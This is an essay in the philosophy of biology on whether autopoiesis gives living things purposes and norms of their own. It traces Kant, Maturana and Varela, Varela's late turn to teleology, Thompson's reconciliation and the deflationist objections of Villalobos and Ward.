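# Does Self-Production Give Living Things Purposes and Norms of Their Own?

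## Self-production, purpose and norms: the question

Autopoiesis, from the Greek words for "self" and "making", is the organization of a system that keeps producing its own parts and so remains a distinct unit. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term in the early 1970s and proposed it as a definition of life. A bacterium is a common example. It takes in sugar and other small molecules and builds from them the enzymes that run its chemistry. It uses those enzymes to make more enzymes and to rebuild the membrane that holds the cell together. A clock doesn't make its own parts, so when a gear wears out, the clock stops until somebody replaces the gear.

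The clock's movements are for telling the time, because a maker built the clock for that and an owner uses it for that. Nobody built the bacterium, but its activity may still be for something, perhaps for keeping the bacterium going. In that case, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it, whether or not anybody is observing. Or perhaps the chemical cycles simply continue for as long as the bacterium lasts, and any purpose is something observers attribute to them. Philosophers and biologists defend both views, often while agreeing on all the chemistry.

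### What self-production is

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components, where the components do two things. Through their interactions they continuously regenerate the network that produced them. They also make the network a concrete unit in the space where they exist, by settling what belongs to it and what lies outside. In a cell the enzymes do most of the regenerating and the membrane most of the bounding, but neither job gets done alone: without a membrane the enzymes drift apart and the reactions stop, and without the reactions there is soon no membrane. ("Machine" carries no suggestion of a builder here. It signals that relations among physical parts explain the system, with no vital force on top.)

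Unlike an autopoietic network, a car does not produce its own parts. It consists of interlocking processes, but a factory makes the parts. A crystal owes its identity to the spatial arrangement of its components, which can remain static. An autopoietic network has to stay active, because relations of production exist only while production is going on.

Maturana and Varela rely heavily on a distinction between organization and structure. A system's organization is the set of relations that make it the kind of system it is. Its structure is the particular components and relations that realize that organization. A brass clock and a plastic clock share an organization but differ in structure. A bacterium's structure changes from minute to minute as molecules come and go, but its organization stays the same for as long as it lives. Maturana and Varela therefore describe autopoiesis as an odd case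 of homeostasis, which is the holding steady of some variable, such as body temperature. In autopoiesis, the variable is the system's own organization. They present this as a consequence of the definition, although it can sound like an achievement or even an effort, since a system that failed to keep its organization would no longer be autopoietic.

Organizational closure is a wider notion, in which each process of a network depends on others in the same network. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote Varela's formal 1979 definition by way of the philosopher Evan Thompson. The processes must depend on one another for their generation and for their realization as a network, they must constitute the system as a unity, and they must determine which interactions with the environment are possible for it. Thompson counts nervous systems and immune systems as closed in this sense,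 along with single cells. Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, describe Maturana and Varela's view as one of organizational closure with structural openness, since matter and energy pass through the cell while the processes that depend on one another remain inside it.

Thompson uses "autonomy" for both closure and self-government, and Villalobos and Ward point out that only self-government sounds normative. The definitions of autopoiesis and closure don't include needs, benefits or aims, so anyone who thinks that self-production brings purpose with it needs to argue for that separately.

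### Kant's natural purposes

Much of the dispute already existed by 1790, when Immanuel Kant asked in the *Critique of Judgement* what distinguishes a tree from a watch. He first set aside cases where one thing merely happens to suit another, which he called relative purposiveness. For example, the retreating sea left sandy soil in northern countries, and pines grow well on sand, but that is no reason to think the sea left the sand for the pines. Kant was looking for inner purposiveness, which a thing would have when considered by itself.

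Kant provisionally proposed that a thing is a natural purpose if it is "both cause and effect of itself". A tree meets this condition in three ways. It produces other trees of its kind, it grows by turning outside matter into its own sort of material, and its parts maintain one another. The tree produces the leaves, the leaves support the tree, and repeatedly stripping the leaves kills it. In a watch, by contrast, one wheel moves another but does not produce it, and the watch does not replace lost parts or repair itself.

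Kant then restated the formula more strictly, as two conditions. First, the parts of a natural purpose must be possible only through their relation to the whole. A watch also meets this condition, since every wheel is there for the sake of the watch. Second, the parts must be both cause and effect of one another's form, which is true of organisms but not watches.

The condition of reciprocal production looks much like autopoiesis, and Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, hold that Kant anticipated the modern definition "almost literally". But Maturana and Varela's definition has no obvious counterpart to the dependence of the parts on the whole, which was central to Kant's account, unless the network itself counts as the whole. *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, a recent paper in the philosophy of biology, asks why parts that produce one another should amount to anything more than complicated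 mechanism. It answers on Kant's behalf that the parts of an organism seem to act according to an idea of the whole, and that Kant could model such an idea only on the plan of an artefact.

Ordinary causes come before their effects, but where there is a purpose, the result seems to help explain what led up to it. Kant was cautious about attributing purposes to organisms because he knew of only one way this could happen, which is for somebody to have the result in mind. The thought of collecting rent, for example, leads an owner to build a house. Nobody has observed such a thought producing a tree. Kant wrote in §75 that we do not observe purposes in nature but "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought". He called the concept of a natural purpose regulative, meaning that it is a rule for investigating organisms, rather than constitutive, which would make it knowledge of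 what organisms are.

Kant traced the need for the rule to the human mind. People understand a whole by starting from its parts and working out what they form together. When the parts seem to depend on the whole, people can only picture the whole as a plan that came first. A mind that grasped wholes directly might have no use for purposes. Kant did not expect human beings to outgrow the need, and he thought it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain the production of a blade of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. Yet in the same passage he called it presumptuous to deny that nature might contain a hidden mechanism sufficient to produce one.

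So both sides can quote Kant. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, sort his heirs into a heuristic group, who keep purpose as a tool for finding mechanisms, and a naturalistic group, who think that inner purposiveness is a real feature of organisms which Kant glimpsed but could not accommodate. It is also unclear whether "natural purpose" makes sense at all, since it seems to require regarding the same object as both a product of design and a product of nature (*Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The Kant scholar Hannah Ginsborg replies that we can regard organisms as subject to standards without supposing that anybody designed them to meet those standards. Gambarotto thinks the notion is still incoherent, because Kant never separated purpose from intention. Ginsborg's reply seems more promising for anyone who wants norms without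 a designer, but the fact that we can hold organisms to standards does not yet show that they have standards of their own.

### Kinds of purpose

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, illustrates extrinsic purpose with a knife, whose function comes from whoever made it or uses it. A system would have intrinsic purpose because of what it is, without a designer, user or observer supplying the end. As-if purpose is only a convenient way of describing something. For example, people say "the river is trying to reach the sea" as shorthand for an explanation about gradients, without meaning that the river has aims.

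Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomy" in 1958 so that biologists could speak of goal-directedness in organisms without seeming to invoke a mysterious force. In 1974 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr defined as teleonomic any process or behaviour that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program, meaning above all the genetic program. Weber and Varela treat teleonomy as another name for as-if purpose. That fits some uses of the word better than it fits Mayr's, because on his definition the goal-directedness is real and has a physical cause in the genes. Nahas objects that Pittendrigh and Mayr both modelled the organism on an artefact, and so lost the distinction between a purpose that comes from outside and one that does not.

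Natural selection explains how cells came to have parts that fit together so well, and on some theories it also gives those parts their functions. Gambarotto and Nahas argue that it settles the question of intelligent design but not the wider question of purpose. If chemists assembled a self-producing cell, it would have no ancestors and no history of selection, but one could still ask whether its activity was for anything. The answer could be yes if purpose depends on self-production, but would have to be no, or not yet, if it depends on selection.

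The term "naturalising" purpose is also ambiguous in these debates. Following Nahas and Carl Sachs, *With Kant, Beyond Kant* separates two meanings: showing that appeals to purpose are valid explanations in biology, and showing that organisms really are purposive. One can accept the first without the second. Kant thought biologists could not do without the concept of purpose, but he declined to ascribe purposes to the organisms themselves.

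### What self-production is supposed to ground

People who say that self-production grounds purpose usually have more than one claim in mind, and the claims are not equally contentious.

The least contentious idea is mutual production, meaning that the parts and the whole produce one another. In a living cell this is a biochemical fact, and neither side denies it.

Some bacteria tumble about until they happen to face a higher concentration of sugar, and then they swim towards it. This behaviour can seem directed at the sugar, as a reach is directed at a cup. Weber and Varela go further and hold that sucrose has no significance as food until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep going. On their view, the bacterium's relation to the molecule turns a neutral environment into a meaningful one.

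The boldest claim is that the system has norms, meaning that things can go well or badly for it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* takes up an example from the philosopher Philippe Huneman. The laws of physics explain a healthy chick and a non-viable one in the same way, and neither is a failure by those laws. Calling one a failure requires a standard, and the question is whether that standard comes from the chick's own organization or from us.

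These claims can hold separately. A reaction network might regenerate itself in a uniform bath of nutrients without being directed at anything. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship's engine is directed at something outside itself, at least in its behaviour, but it does not benefit from reaching the ship. Heat can arguably harm a dormant spore that is not directed at anything. A purpose in the ordinary sense involves both directedness and norms, since the activity aims at something and can fall short of it. Evidence for mutual production is therefore not by itself evidence for purpose.

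"Ground" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the organization entails purpose, so that anything that produces itself has purposes for that reason alone. Weber and Varela suggest this reading when they call self-production "already and inevitably a self-affirmation". One clear counterexample would refute the entailment, and *On the naturalisation of teleology* proposes autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up their own production. According to the article, autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis but no purpose.

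A more guarded meaning is that self-production constitutes purpose when further conditions are met. In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argues that autopoiesis as originally formulated cannot explain sense-making, the enactivist term for how an organism relates to its surroundings as good, bad or indifferent for itself. He therefore adds adaptivity, an organism's capacity to regulate itself with respect to the conditions under which it stays viable. A purposeless chemical reaction that produces itself would not refute this version, since it might not meet the added condition. The worry is that adaptivity explains the purpose and self-production contributes very little.

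Alternatively, the organization may only be evidence of purpose, as smoke is evidence of fire. There could then be exceptions, but establishing the connection would require cases in which we know about purpose in some other way. Our own lives are the obvious candidate, which is why some enactivists turn to the philosopher Hans Jonas and his appeal to the experience of being alive.

### The two camps

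Enactivism here means the view of Varela in his late work, Thompson, Di Paolo and others that living organization brings with it a point of view and norms. Deflationists, among them Maturana, Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward, hold that self-production is a mechanism like any other and that its apparent purposes come from the observer's description. Varela was once in this group too, since he and Maturana originally called living systems "purposeless". Villalobos and Ward open their paper by pointing out that nobody thinks a candle flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence, and they ask why we should talk that way about a cell. They argue only that the enactivists' conclusion does not follow from the circular dynamics that both camps accept, and they allow that it might have some other support.

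The debate draws on very different kinds of support. Texts and definitions show what the founders claimed and later revised, though a definition cannot give a cell a purpose. Conceptual arguments concern whether directedness and norms follow from closure. Comparisons with flames, storms and reaction networks test the entailment claim in particular, while experiments on bacteria and vesicles, together with computer models of cells, show what regulation adds to bare self-production. First-person experience is the most disputed kind of support, since enactivists treat it as privileged access to what living is, while deflationists suspect that it leads us to read purposes into living things.

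## Why Maturana and Varela denied purpose, and why Varela changed his mind

Maturana and Varela published their essay on autopoiesis in Chile in 1972, and an English version followed in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. In a short chapter called *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, Maturana and Varela (1980) argued that biologists can understand the living organization without any notion of purpose. They concluded, "Living systems, as physical autopoietic machines, are purposeless systems." Thirty years after the essay first appeared, Varela and Andreas Weber argued that organisms have purposes of their own. Varela's reasons for changing his mind are harder to find than his reasons for the original denial.

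### A definition without purposes

In 1960 Maturana began working at the medical school of the University of Chile, where the students in his general biology course kept asking what living things have had in common ever since the first of them appeared. He could list growth, heredity, reproduction and so on, but he couldn't tell when the list was complete without already knowing what a living thing was. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition* he recalls also deciding that any attempt to characterize living systems by purpose or function was "doomed to fail", because such notions are "intrinsically referential". To say what a knife is for, one has to mention somebody who cuts with it. Maturana wanted to define living systems using only their own parts and the relations between them.

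This reasoning fits extrinsic purposes well, but it fits Kant's inner purposiveness less well, because there the leaves are for the tree and the tree is not for anybody. Maturana and Varela say that an observer also picks out the state that counts as the goal when the functions are inside a system, but they assert this more than they argue for it. They were opposing biologists such as Jacques Monod, who explained the organism by a plan that belonged to its species, so it was natural for them to insist that the plan was not in the organism.

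Maturana and Varela claimed that autopoiesis is necessary and sufficient for life, and that reproduction, development and evolution all follow from it given the right historical circumstances. If so, biologists who have this definition of life don't also need the concept of purpose. For Maturana and Varela, an embryo is a complete living unit at every moment rather than an unfinished adult, and the idea that it is developing towards something comes from an observer who has both the embryo and the adult in mind.

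But a definition can leave out something that every instance has, and this one leaves out energy. Maturana and Varela state that thermodynamic considerations do not enter into their characterization of the autopoietic organization, although they knew that a cell soon dies without a supply of energy. They took energy for granted as part of the structure that realizes the organization in a particular case. Bich and Arnellos complain that the theory is too abstract here and leaves adaptive interaction, thermodynamics and the instability of living systems underdeveloped. So the definition may show that we can identify living things without mentioning purposes, but it doesn't show that living things have no purposes.

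A deflationist can answer that a description of the structure already includes energy, since the reactions stop without the molecules that carry it, but that no list of molecules and reactions, however long, includes purpose. Maturana and Varela argue roughly this when they write that purpose and function "have no explanatory value", because these words do not refer to any process operating in the system. An enzyme speeds up a reaction because of its shape and chemistry, and it would do so whether or not the product was useful to the cell. They treat genetic coding the same way. DNA takes part in making specific proteins, but calling this a code describes the cell as though an engineer had designed it. They regard even regulation, on which Di Paolo later based his account of purpose, as only a way of describing things.

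Maturana and Varela did think that talking about purpose helps people communicate, even though a device's purpose is not one of its parts. Someone who hears that a device is for peeling apples can work out roughly how its parts must be arranged, without a long explanation.

This is a better argument than the appeal to the definition, but it assumes that only operating processes explain anything. Nahas rejects that assumption. He holds that explaining something by its purpose is a separate kind of scientific explanation that can't be reduced to citing causes. If he is right, a purpose explains a process by showing what the process contributes to, without acting on any molecules, so we shouldn't expect to find it among the molecular causes.

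### Structural determinism

Maturana also held a general principle, structural determinism, which says that a system's present structure fixes how it changes and outside events only trigger the change. His example, quoted by Villalobos and Ward, is a tape recorder that plays music when somebody presses a button. "You do not instruct it," Maturana says. "You trigger it." The same push on a washing machine would start a wash, because the machine's structure determines what the push does.

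The same goes for a bacterium that meets a sugar molecule. The sugar binds to a receptor in the membrane, and what happens next depends on the receptor and the chemistry behind it. A bacterium without that receptor would not respond to the same molecule. The surroundings still make a difference. Dropping the tape recorder will break it, but where it breaks depends on how the manufacturer put it together.

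Structural determinism is the principle that nothing can happen in a thing that its make-up does not allow, so it holds of every physical system, living or not. In *Metadesign*, a later essay, Maturana remarks that even the Catholic Church accepts the principle, since it classes a violation as a miracle. If self-determination means that outside events do not determine how a system responds, then even a tape recorder has it. This is awkward for enactivists, who often present self-determination as a mark of the living.

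The principle rules out purposes that require a future state to cause an earlier one. A bacterium swims because of how it is now, and the sugar it will find has no influence on its motors. But enactivists don't believe in backward causation either. They can say that if a bacterium has a purpose, the purpose depends on how the bacterium is now.

The difficulty is clear in the case of human beings, whom Maturana explicitly calls structure-determined systems like any other. Someone who crosses a room to get a glass of water does so because of the present state of their brain and muscles, but we don't usually conclude that they had no purpose in crossing it. Maturana and Varela even mention organisms that appear able to specify a purpose in advance, such as themselves in writing their book. If structural determinism ruled out purposes, it would rule out theirs. It seems more plausible that the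 principle is compatible with purposes, and that a separate argument would be needed to show that bacteria lack them.

The principle is also an odd basis for deciding what nature cannot contain. Maturana himself describes it as an abstraction from the regularities of daily life, and says that it does not reflect any aspect of an independent reality.

### The observer's two domains

Maturana (1970) writes that "anything said is said by an observer" in *Biology of Cognition*, the essay from which the theory of autopoiesis grew. An observer can see an organism and its surroundings at the same time and relate one to the other, but on Maturana's account the organism has no such view of itself.

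Maturana later distinguished two domains in which a living system exists. One is the domain of its composition, which physiologists study and where the network of molecular production runs. The other is the medium in which it lives as a whole, where an elephant exists as an elephant. He holds that these domains do not intersect and that nobody can deduce what happens in one from what happens in the other. An observer can only notice that changes in the two go together.

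In the first domain, a bacterium consists of proteins that change shape and motors that turn one way or the other. In the second, a cell moves towards sugar. An observer who sees both domains can say that the motors turn in order to bring the cell to the sugar, but nothing in the motors corresponds to "in order to". Maturana gives a more abstract example in his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*. Suppose component A acts on B, B then acts on C, and as a result the system makes less of D. Each step is an interaction between neighbours. An observer of the whole system may say that A controls the production of D, although A and D never interact directly.

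This argument may rule out more than purpose. In the same introduction, Maturana regrets having spoken of causal relations in his 1970 essay, because causality too belongs to the domain of descriptions. In the essay he also says that a continuously changing unit keeps its identity "only with respect to the observer". If belonging to an observer's description counts against purpose, it also counts against causes and against the cell's being one thing. Autopoietic theory needs the cell to be one thing. Maturana and Varela seem to have noticed this problem, since two years after the essay they wrote that autopoietic machines maintain an identity that does not depend on their interactions with an observer.

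A deflationist can reasonably avoid this problem by distinguishing between kinds of description. Reports of which molecule acts on its neighbour are descriptions too, but together they are enough to describe the whole circle of production. They don't support the further claim that the circle runs in order to keep the cell alive, which singles out one result as the one that counts. The objection is then that purpose is an unsupported addition, and this objection depends little on the point about observers. Villalobos and Ward reason this way when they argue that a circle has no direction.

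Maturana's earlier prose was full of the words he later rejected. In a 1970 essay he wrote that the function of the circular organization is to produce and maintain itself. He also wrote that this organization "implies the prediction" that an interaction that happened once will happen again, and he called living systems inferential systems. But "prediction" has a very thin meaning in the essay. If a cell's chemistry depends on sugar and no more sugar arrives, the cell falls apart, and the failed prediction consists only in that. This weakens the argument an enactivist might draw from the passage, that purposive language is hard to avoid when describing life.

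### Varela's emails

Varela held to the denial for about two decades. According to Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, he was still resisting the idea that autopoiesis involves anything purposive in articles up to the early 1990s. By then he was moving towards phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it, which is where Thompson saw an inconsistency.

Thompson and Varela, who had both been reading Kant and Hans Jonas, discussed purpose by email in June 1999. Jonas argued that one cannot recognize a thing as alive without recognizing it as purposive, and that only an embodied agent who knows purpose from its own case can do that. Thompson asked whether Varela would keep his old position despite this argument. Varela replied that he was "still quite suspicious" of the appeal to purpose. He preferred to "shift the accent" to sense-making, which he thought more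 constructive than an "elusive principle of purpose". He said that all living things had this basic capacity, though it was silly to treat a cell's cognition as just like an animal's. Whether sense-making turned into teleology was, he said, "another matter".

Thompson did not think sense-making could be separated from purpose. A bacterium that makes sense of its surroundings is oriented towards some things and away from others, and that already sounds like purpose. When he pressed the point again in December, Varela said that he had come to a "broader view", and that "in a funny way you do recover a full fledged teleology". He added that this teleology is intrinsic to "life in action" and needs no extra source of the kind he associated with Kant.

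Thompson reports only phrases from these emails, in an endnote to a tribute to a friend, and they include Varela's conclusion but not his argument. They do show that he changed his mind about purpose late and with some reluctance. They also suggest that the idea of sense-making led him to do so, since he had accepted it in June and was prepared to call it purposive by December. The crucial step may therefore have been deciding that "sense-making", a word he already used, implied purpose. Thompson does not mention any experiment or new fact about cells that prompted the change.

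In their published paper, Weber and Varela say that purpose has customarily been seen, since Kant, as "a bias added by the observer." Varela had defended very nearly the same view in the 1970s, but Thompson notes that the paper neither mentions his change of mind nor gives reasons for it. It also doesn't return to the claim that living things are machines, which is surprising in a paper about Kant, who thought that organisms differ fundamentally from machines. Varela died in 2001, the year before the paper appeared.

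Thompson offers his own explanations for the change. Varela had studied phenomenology and biologists influenced by Kant, and found there a notion of purpose different from the teleonomy he and Maturana had attacked. Varela was also seriously ill in his last years and had received a liver transplant. Thompson wonders whether this made the struggle to stay alive newly vivid to him, though he says Varela may not have put this reason into words. This suggestion may well be true, but it would explain why Varela changed his mind without showing that he was right to, unless one's own experience of living is evidence about what living is, as Jonas believed.

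### Thompson's reconciliation

Thompson thinks Varela's earlier and later views are compatible. He agrees with the 1972 essay that purpose is not part of the autopoietic organization, since one can state the conditions for molecular self-production without words like "goal" or "function". He also agrees with the later Varela that living things have purposes, because he takes purpose to be sense-making, which belongs to the relation between a concrete autopoietic system and its surroundings.

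Sucrose is food only in relation to a bacterium that can digest it. A complete definition of autopoiesis would not mention this relation, just as a complete definition of a key would not mention any particular door. But the relation can still exist whenever an actual bacterium is in sucrose.

Thompson's reading of the original text is only half convincing. Maturana and Varela do say repeatedly that purpose is not a feature of the organization, but their sentence about "purposeless systems" is about living systems, and specifically physical ones. Thompson would have to stress the word "as", so that living systems lack purposes when one considers them merely as autopoietic machines. Perhaps Maturana and Varela meant that, but it is a much weaker claim than most readers will take from the sentence, and it would have been strange to leave it unsaid for so long.

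Varela called the new teleology intrinsic, whereas Thompson says that it is "not an intrinsic organizational property" but a relational one. They probably disagree only about the word. As Nahas points out, calling a purpose intrinsic is different from calling a property intrinsic in the metaphysician's sense, which means that the property does not depend on anything outside the thing that has it. A purpose can be intrinsic because no designer or user supplies it, and still involve the organism's surroundings.

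Maturana would have had a different objection. In his introduction to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, he says that the pairing of system and environment exists only in an observer's cognition of the system. Thompson has therefore moved purpose into the relation between system and environment, which is where Maturana thought observers put it. But a relation can exist without an observer. Salt dissolves in water whether or not a chemist is present, and sugar nourishes bacteria in ponds that nobody has looked at. The deflationist should instead say that nourishing is a real chemical relation but nobody has yet shown that it is purposive. The reconciliation doesn't show this either, because it only identifies where purpose would be if there were any.

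Thompson also questions whether living things are machines. He draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that everything that brings about a process in an organism is produced within the organism, and that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can simulate a system that is closed in this way. If Rosen is right, and if autopoietic systems belong to the class he described, then organisms are not machines in the sense of being computable. But this wouldn't refute Maturana's claim, because he means by "machine" a system whose present structure fixes its next change, and a system could meet that condition even if no computer could predict the change. It also isn't obvious why a process that computers cannot simulate should have a purpose.

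### Cognition without mind

Mario Villalobos instead defended the theory as it stood before Varela revised it. He starts from a claim that enactivists also like to quote. Maturana wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition", and he meant this to cover organisms with no nervous system. To enactivists this sounds like an early version of sense-making, but Villalobos takes the cognition in question to be only know-how. A spider knows how to build a web without being able to say anything about webs, and a bacterium knows how to live in a pond in much the same sense.

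Only mechanical coupling underlies the know-how. An organism and its surroundings keep triggering changes in each other, and these changes fit together as long as the organism survives. Maturana did not think such coupling was unique to life. A new shoe and a foot also alter each other until they fit, and the state of the shoe isn't about the foot. On this account, being alive is enough for cognition but not for mind, because mental states are about things. Villalobos (2014), in *The Biological Roots of Cognition and the Social Origins of Mind*, argues that this aboutness first appears with language and that private thought develops from public talk. He calls this part of his proposal exploratory.

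More recently, Villalobos (2022) argued in *The Concept of Mind and Cognition in the Autopoietic Theory* that the theory establishes no intrinsic, necessary link between life and "cognitive/mental phenomena". This looks like a retreat from the claim that life suffices for cognition, though he may be using "cognitive" here in a richer sense, closer to "mental". Either way, his case against purpose in bacteria does not depend on whether their know-how counts as cognition.

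Deflationists can use the idea that mind begins with language to answer an obvious puzzle. Observers who project purposes onto living things presumably have purposes themselves, but they are also living things, which are supposed to be purposeless. Nahas raises a similar problem for anybody who models organisms on artefacts, since a knife has a function only because there are already agents with goals. Villalobos can reply that human observers have purposes because they talk, not because they metabolize. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a dog digging for a bone has no aim, unless its dealings with other animals come close enough to language. Some deflationists may accept that. Others might prefer to say that purposes begin with brains, which would still leave the bacterium without any.

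### Does naturalism rule out purpose?

These arguments rest on a general view that Villalobos calls Strict Naturalism. He grants that living beings are unusually complex, but holds that they do not differ in metaphysical kind from rivers or stars. Scientists don't use goals or norms to explain how rivers and stars behave, so he thinks they shouldn't explain the behaviour of living beings that way either. He says his thesis "first assumes, then justifies and defends" this stance.

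The defence matters because anyone who starts from the assumption alone has settled the question before looking at any organism. Nobody infers from rivers' lack of genes that organisms lack them too. Villalobos would say that genes are ordinary molecules, whereas purposes would be something metaphysically new. But enactivists hold that purpose arises from a certain arrangement of ordinary matter, with nothing added. If they are right, purpose is as natural as digestion, and naturalism alone gives no reason to exclude it.

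Villalobos draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby to explain why organisms would look purposive even if they weren't. Living things are stable in many respects at once, and a stable system tends to return to the same condition after a disturbance. A marble nudged in a bowl rolls back to the bottom, and we don't say it wants to be there. When a system has very many such tendencies, and they interact, the result can look like striving. This explanation removes one reason for believing that organisms have purposes, which is that nothing else could account for their seeming to. It doesn't prove that they have none, since they may look purposive because they do have purposes.

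A deflationist can also appeal to simplicity. Both sides accept the chemistry that explains how the bacterium gets to the sugar, so anyone who wants to add a purpose should say what it explains. This seems fair, as long as the deflationist doesn't insist in advance that only a further mechanism would count as an answer. Villalobos and Ward leave the choice between strict naturalism and enactivism open and test only the step from self-production to purpose. To take that step, the enactivist needs an argument from the circular chemistry of the cell to a purpose.

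## The argument from self-production to purpose, and the objection that a circle has no direction

Weber and Varela offer such an argument, though they spread it over several pages and mix it with commentary on Kant and Jonas. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A cell keeps producing its own parts and its own boundary, and so makes itself an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
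2. The cell's activity maintains that individual.
3. Maintaining itself is therefore the cell's basic purpose.
4. Things in the surroundings therefore matter to the cell, depending on whether they help or hinder it in maintaining itself.

Weber and Varela find two kinds of purpose in a self-producing cell. The cell has the purpose of maintaining its own identity, and because of that it also gives meaning to its surroundings. They use "environment" for the physical influences that reach the cell, and "world" for the same influences as they bear on its staying alive.

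### Where concern comes in

Premise 1 is close to a definition if "individual" means only a distinct unit, because an autopoietic network makes itself one by definition. But Weber and Varela use the word to mean more, since they say that an individual that produces itself is by that very fact "a locus of sensation and agency". The definition doesn't mention sensation, and they give no argument for moving from a bounded unit to something with a point of view.

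It is also true by definition that the cell's activity maintains the cell, as long as this describes only a result. But Weber and Varela write that changes in an organism must be "always directed to maintain the process of self-realization", and "directed" means more than having a result. A cell gives off heat and waste as reliably as it renews its membrane, but nobody thinks the cell's purpose is to heat its surroundings.

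The membrane can be treated differently from the waste because the chemistry would carry on if the waste vanished, but would soon stop without a new membrane. So self-maintenance is the result the activity depends on. This is probably the best support for premise 3, the claim that the cell's purpose is to maintain itself. But the inference is not compelling, because an activity may depend on a result that isn't its purpose.

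The argument moves from the cell's maintaining itself to its having a purpose through the idea of "concern." Weber and Varela introduce the word when they explain how autopoiesis differs from other kinds of self-organization. In their view, self-production marks the appearance of an individual, of the organism's relation to itself, and of concern. They take the notion from Jonas, who holds that an organism is always at risk of perishing and needs to avoid it. But "need" has two meanings. A thing can need something only in the sense that it can't exist without it, as a rainbow needs sunlight, or it can also have a stake in getting it. The cell's chemistry shows that it needs sugar in the first sense, but not that it has the stake that "concern" suggests.

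Maturana and Varela's definition of self-production doesn't even include the risk of perishing. It leaves out energy, so a self-producing network with an endless supply of materials and no decay would satisfy it without ever being in danger. Real cells are always in danger, so Weber and Varela can add the risk as a fact. They then need to explain why a fragile thing that renews itself has a purpose, when a fragile thing that doesn't, such as a soap bubble, has none.

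Weber and Varela concede that one can describe the circle of metabolism and membrane entirely from the outside, as most biochemists do. They hold that a point of view also exists, but they don't suggest that the biochemists' description leaves out any reaction. They also say that naturalizing purpose and moving beyond Kant requires both the science of self-organization and the study of lived experience. This fits badly with their claim that self-production is "inevitably" a self-affirmation, because if it were, the science alone should be enough.

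Defenders of the argument have an answer to the objection that survival is too meagre to be a purpose. Jonas remarked that if permanence were all that mattered, life should never have started, and that the real question is "duration of what?" On this view, the cell's purpose is to continue in the form it makes for itself, which is more specific than simply lasting. But continuing in a particular form can also be a mere result, so this answer doesn't supply the missing step from self-production to purpose.

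If the cell does have this purpose, premise 4 follows, because sugar serves the purpose and poison thwarts it. Without the purpose, sugar and poison still have different effects, but neither effect is better for the cell. Even if the cell has the purpose, Weber and Varela go too far when they say that every contact with the world has an existential meaning for the organism. A slight warming might speed up a cell's chemistry for a minute and make no difference to its survival.

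### Thompson's five steps to cognition

Thompson takes a similar route in his tribute to Varela, but he numbers his steps and ends at cognition. Here they are, with a note on what kind of step each one is:

1. Life, in its minimal form, is autopoiesis. (A definition.)
2. Autopoiesis gives rise to a self, in the form of a living body. (A definition if "self" means a bounded individual, and an inference if it means more.)
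3. A self gives rise to a world, which is the range of interactions proper to that self. (Close to a definition, since anything with a particular make-up has such a range.)
4. The emergence of a self and a world is sense-making, and it makes the world a place of significance, with things to approach and things to escape. (An inference, although Thompson writes it with an equals sign.)
5. Sense-making is cognition, in the minimal sense of "viable sensorimotor conduct". (A definition.)

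The argument depends mostly on step 4. In step 3, a bacterium's world is little more than the set of things that can affect it, which includes the sugars that fit its receptors but not radio waves. A lock has a world in that sense, because some keys turn it and others don't. In step 4, the bacterium's world contains good and bad things. Thompson attributes this change to the global action of the organism, but he doesn't explain how acting as a whole makes some influences good and others bad.

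The philosopher Margaret Boden objected that step 5 confuses cognition with adaptation. She wanted to keep the word "cognition" for something stricter. Thompson replies that an organism counts as adapted for as long as it doesn't disintegrate, whereas sense-making is the activity that keeps it from disintegrating. The distinction is reasonable, but the dispute has little bearing on the question of purpose, because Thompson would still need to explain significance even if he gave up the word "cognition".

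Thompson introduces concern separately from the five steps, as a translation of what Spinoza called *conatus*, a thing's striving to carry on being. Jonas had objected that Spinoza meant only preservation, while living things constantly move beyond their present state. Thompson traces this constant change to metabolism. A cell can keep its organization only by replacing its matter, so it would die if it stopped. This explains why a cell must keep changing to continue, but not why continuing should be the cell's concern.

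Thompson also can't say that the cell feels its concern. He thinks sense-making doesn't require consciousness, partly because being conscious of something seems to involve being able to form intentions about it, and partly because a felt point of view probably needs a nervous system. This makes his position more believable than Weber and Varela's talk of subjectivity in the simplest organisms. But it also means that the bacterium's concern must be something about its organization or its interactions with the water around it, and a chemist can describe both without mentioning concern.

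### A loop without a beginning

Villalobos and Ward argue against inferring directedness from circular organization. The circle they have in mind runs between sensing and acting. When a bacterium swims, the amount of sugar at its receptors changes. The receptors alter the chemistry inside the cell, which alters the motors, which alter how the cell swims. Part of this loop runs through the water. Maturana called such a system closed because the loop closes through the environment, not because it shuts the environment out.

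Villalobos and Ward start from a point Thompson accepts. In his book *Mind in Life*, he quotes the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who observed that each of an animal's movements responds to a stimulus, but that the animal receives each stimulus only because of how it moved before, so it is impossible to say "which started first". Villalobos and Ward say that we assign a starting point rather than find one, so a biologist may begin with either the stimulus or the movement without being mistaken about the animal.

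Villalobos and Ward think that the organization of sensing and acting is like a circle, which has no start or end and points in no direction. Each stretch of the loop links the stretch before it to the stretch after it, and they conclude that the loop is "strictly symmetric and equivalent in all its portions". If so, nothing about the loop makes the stretch that runs through the water the target of all the others. Maturana went further and said that a living system, in its operation as a closed system, has no inside or outside.

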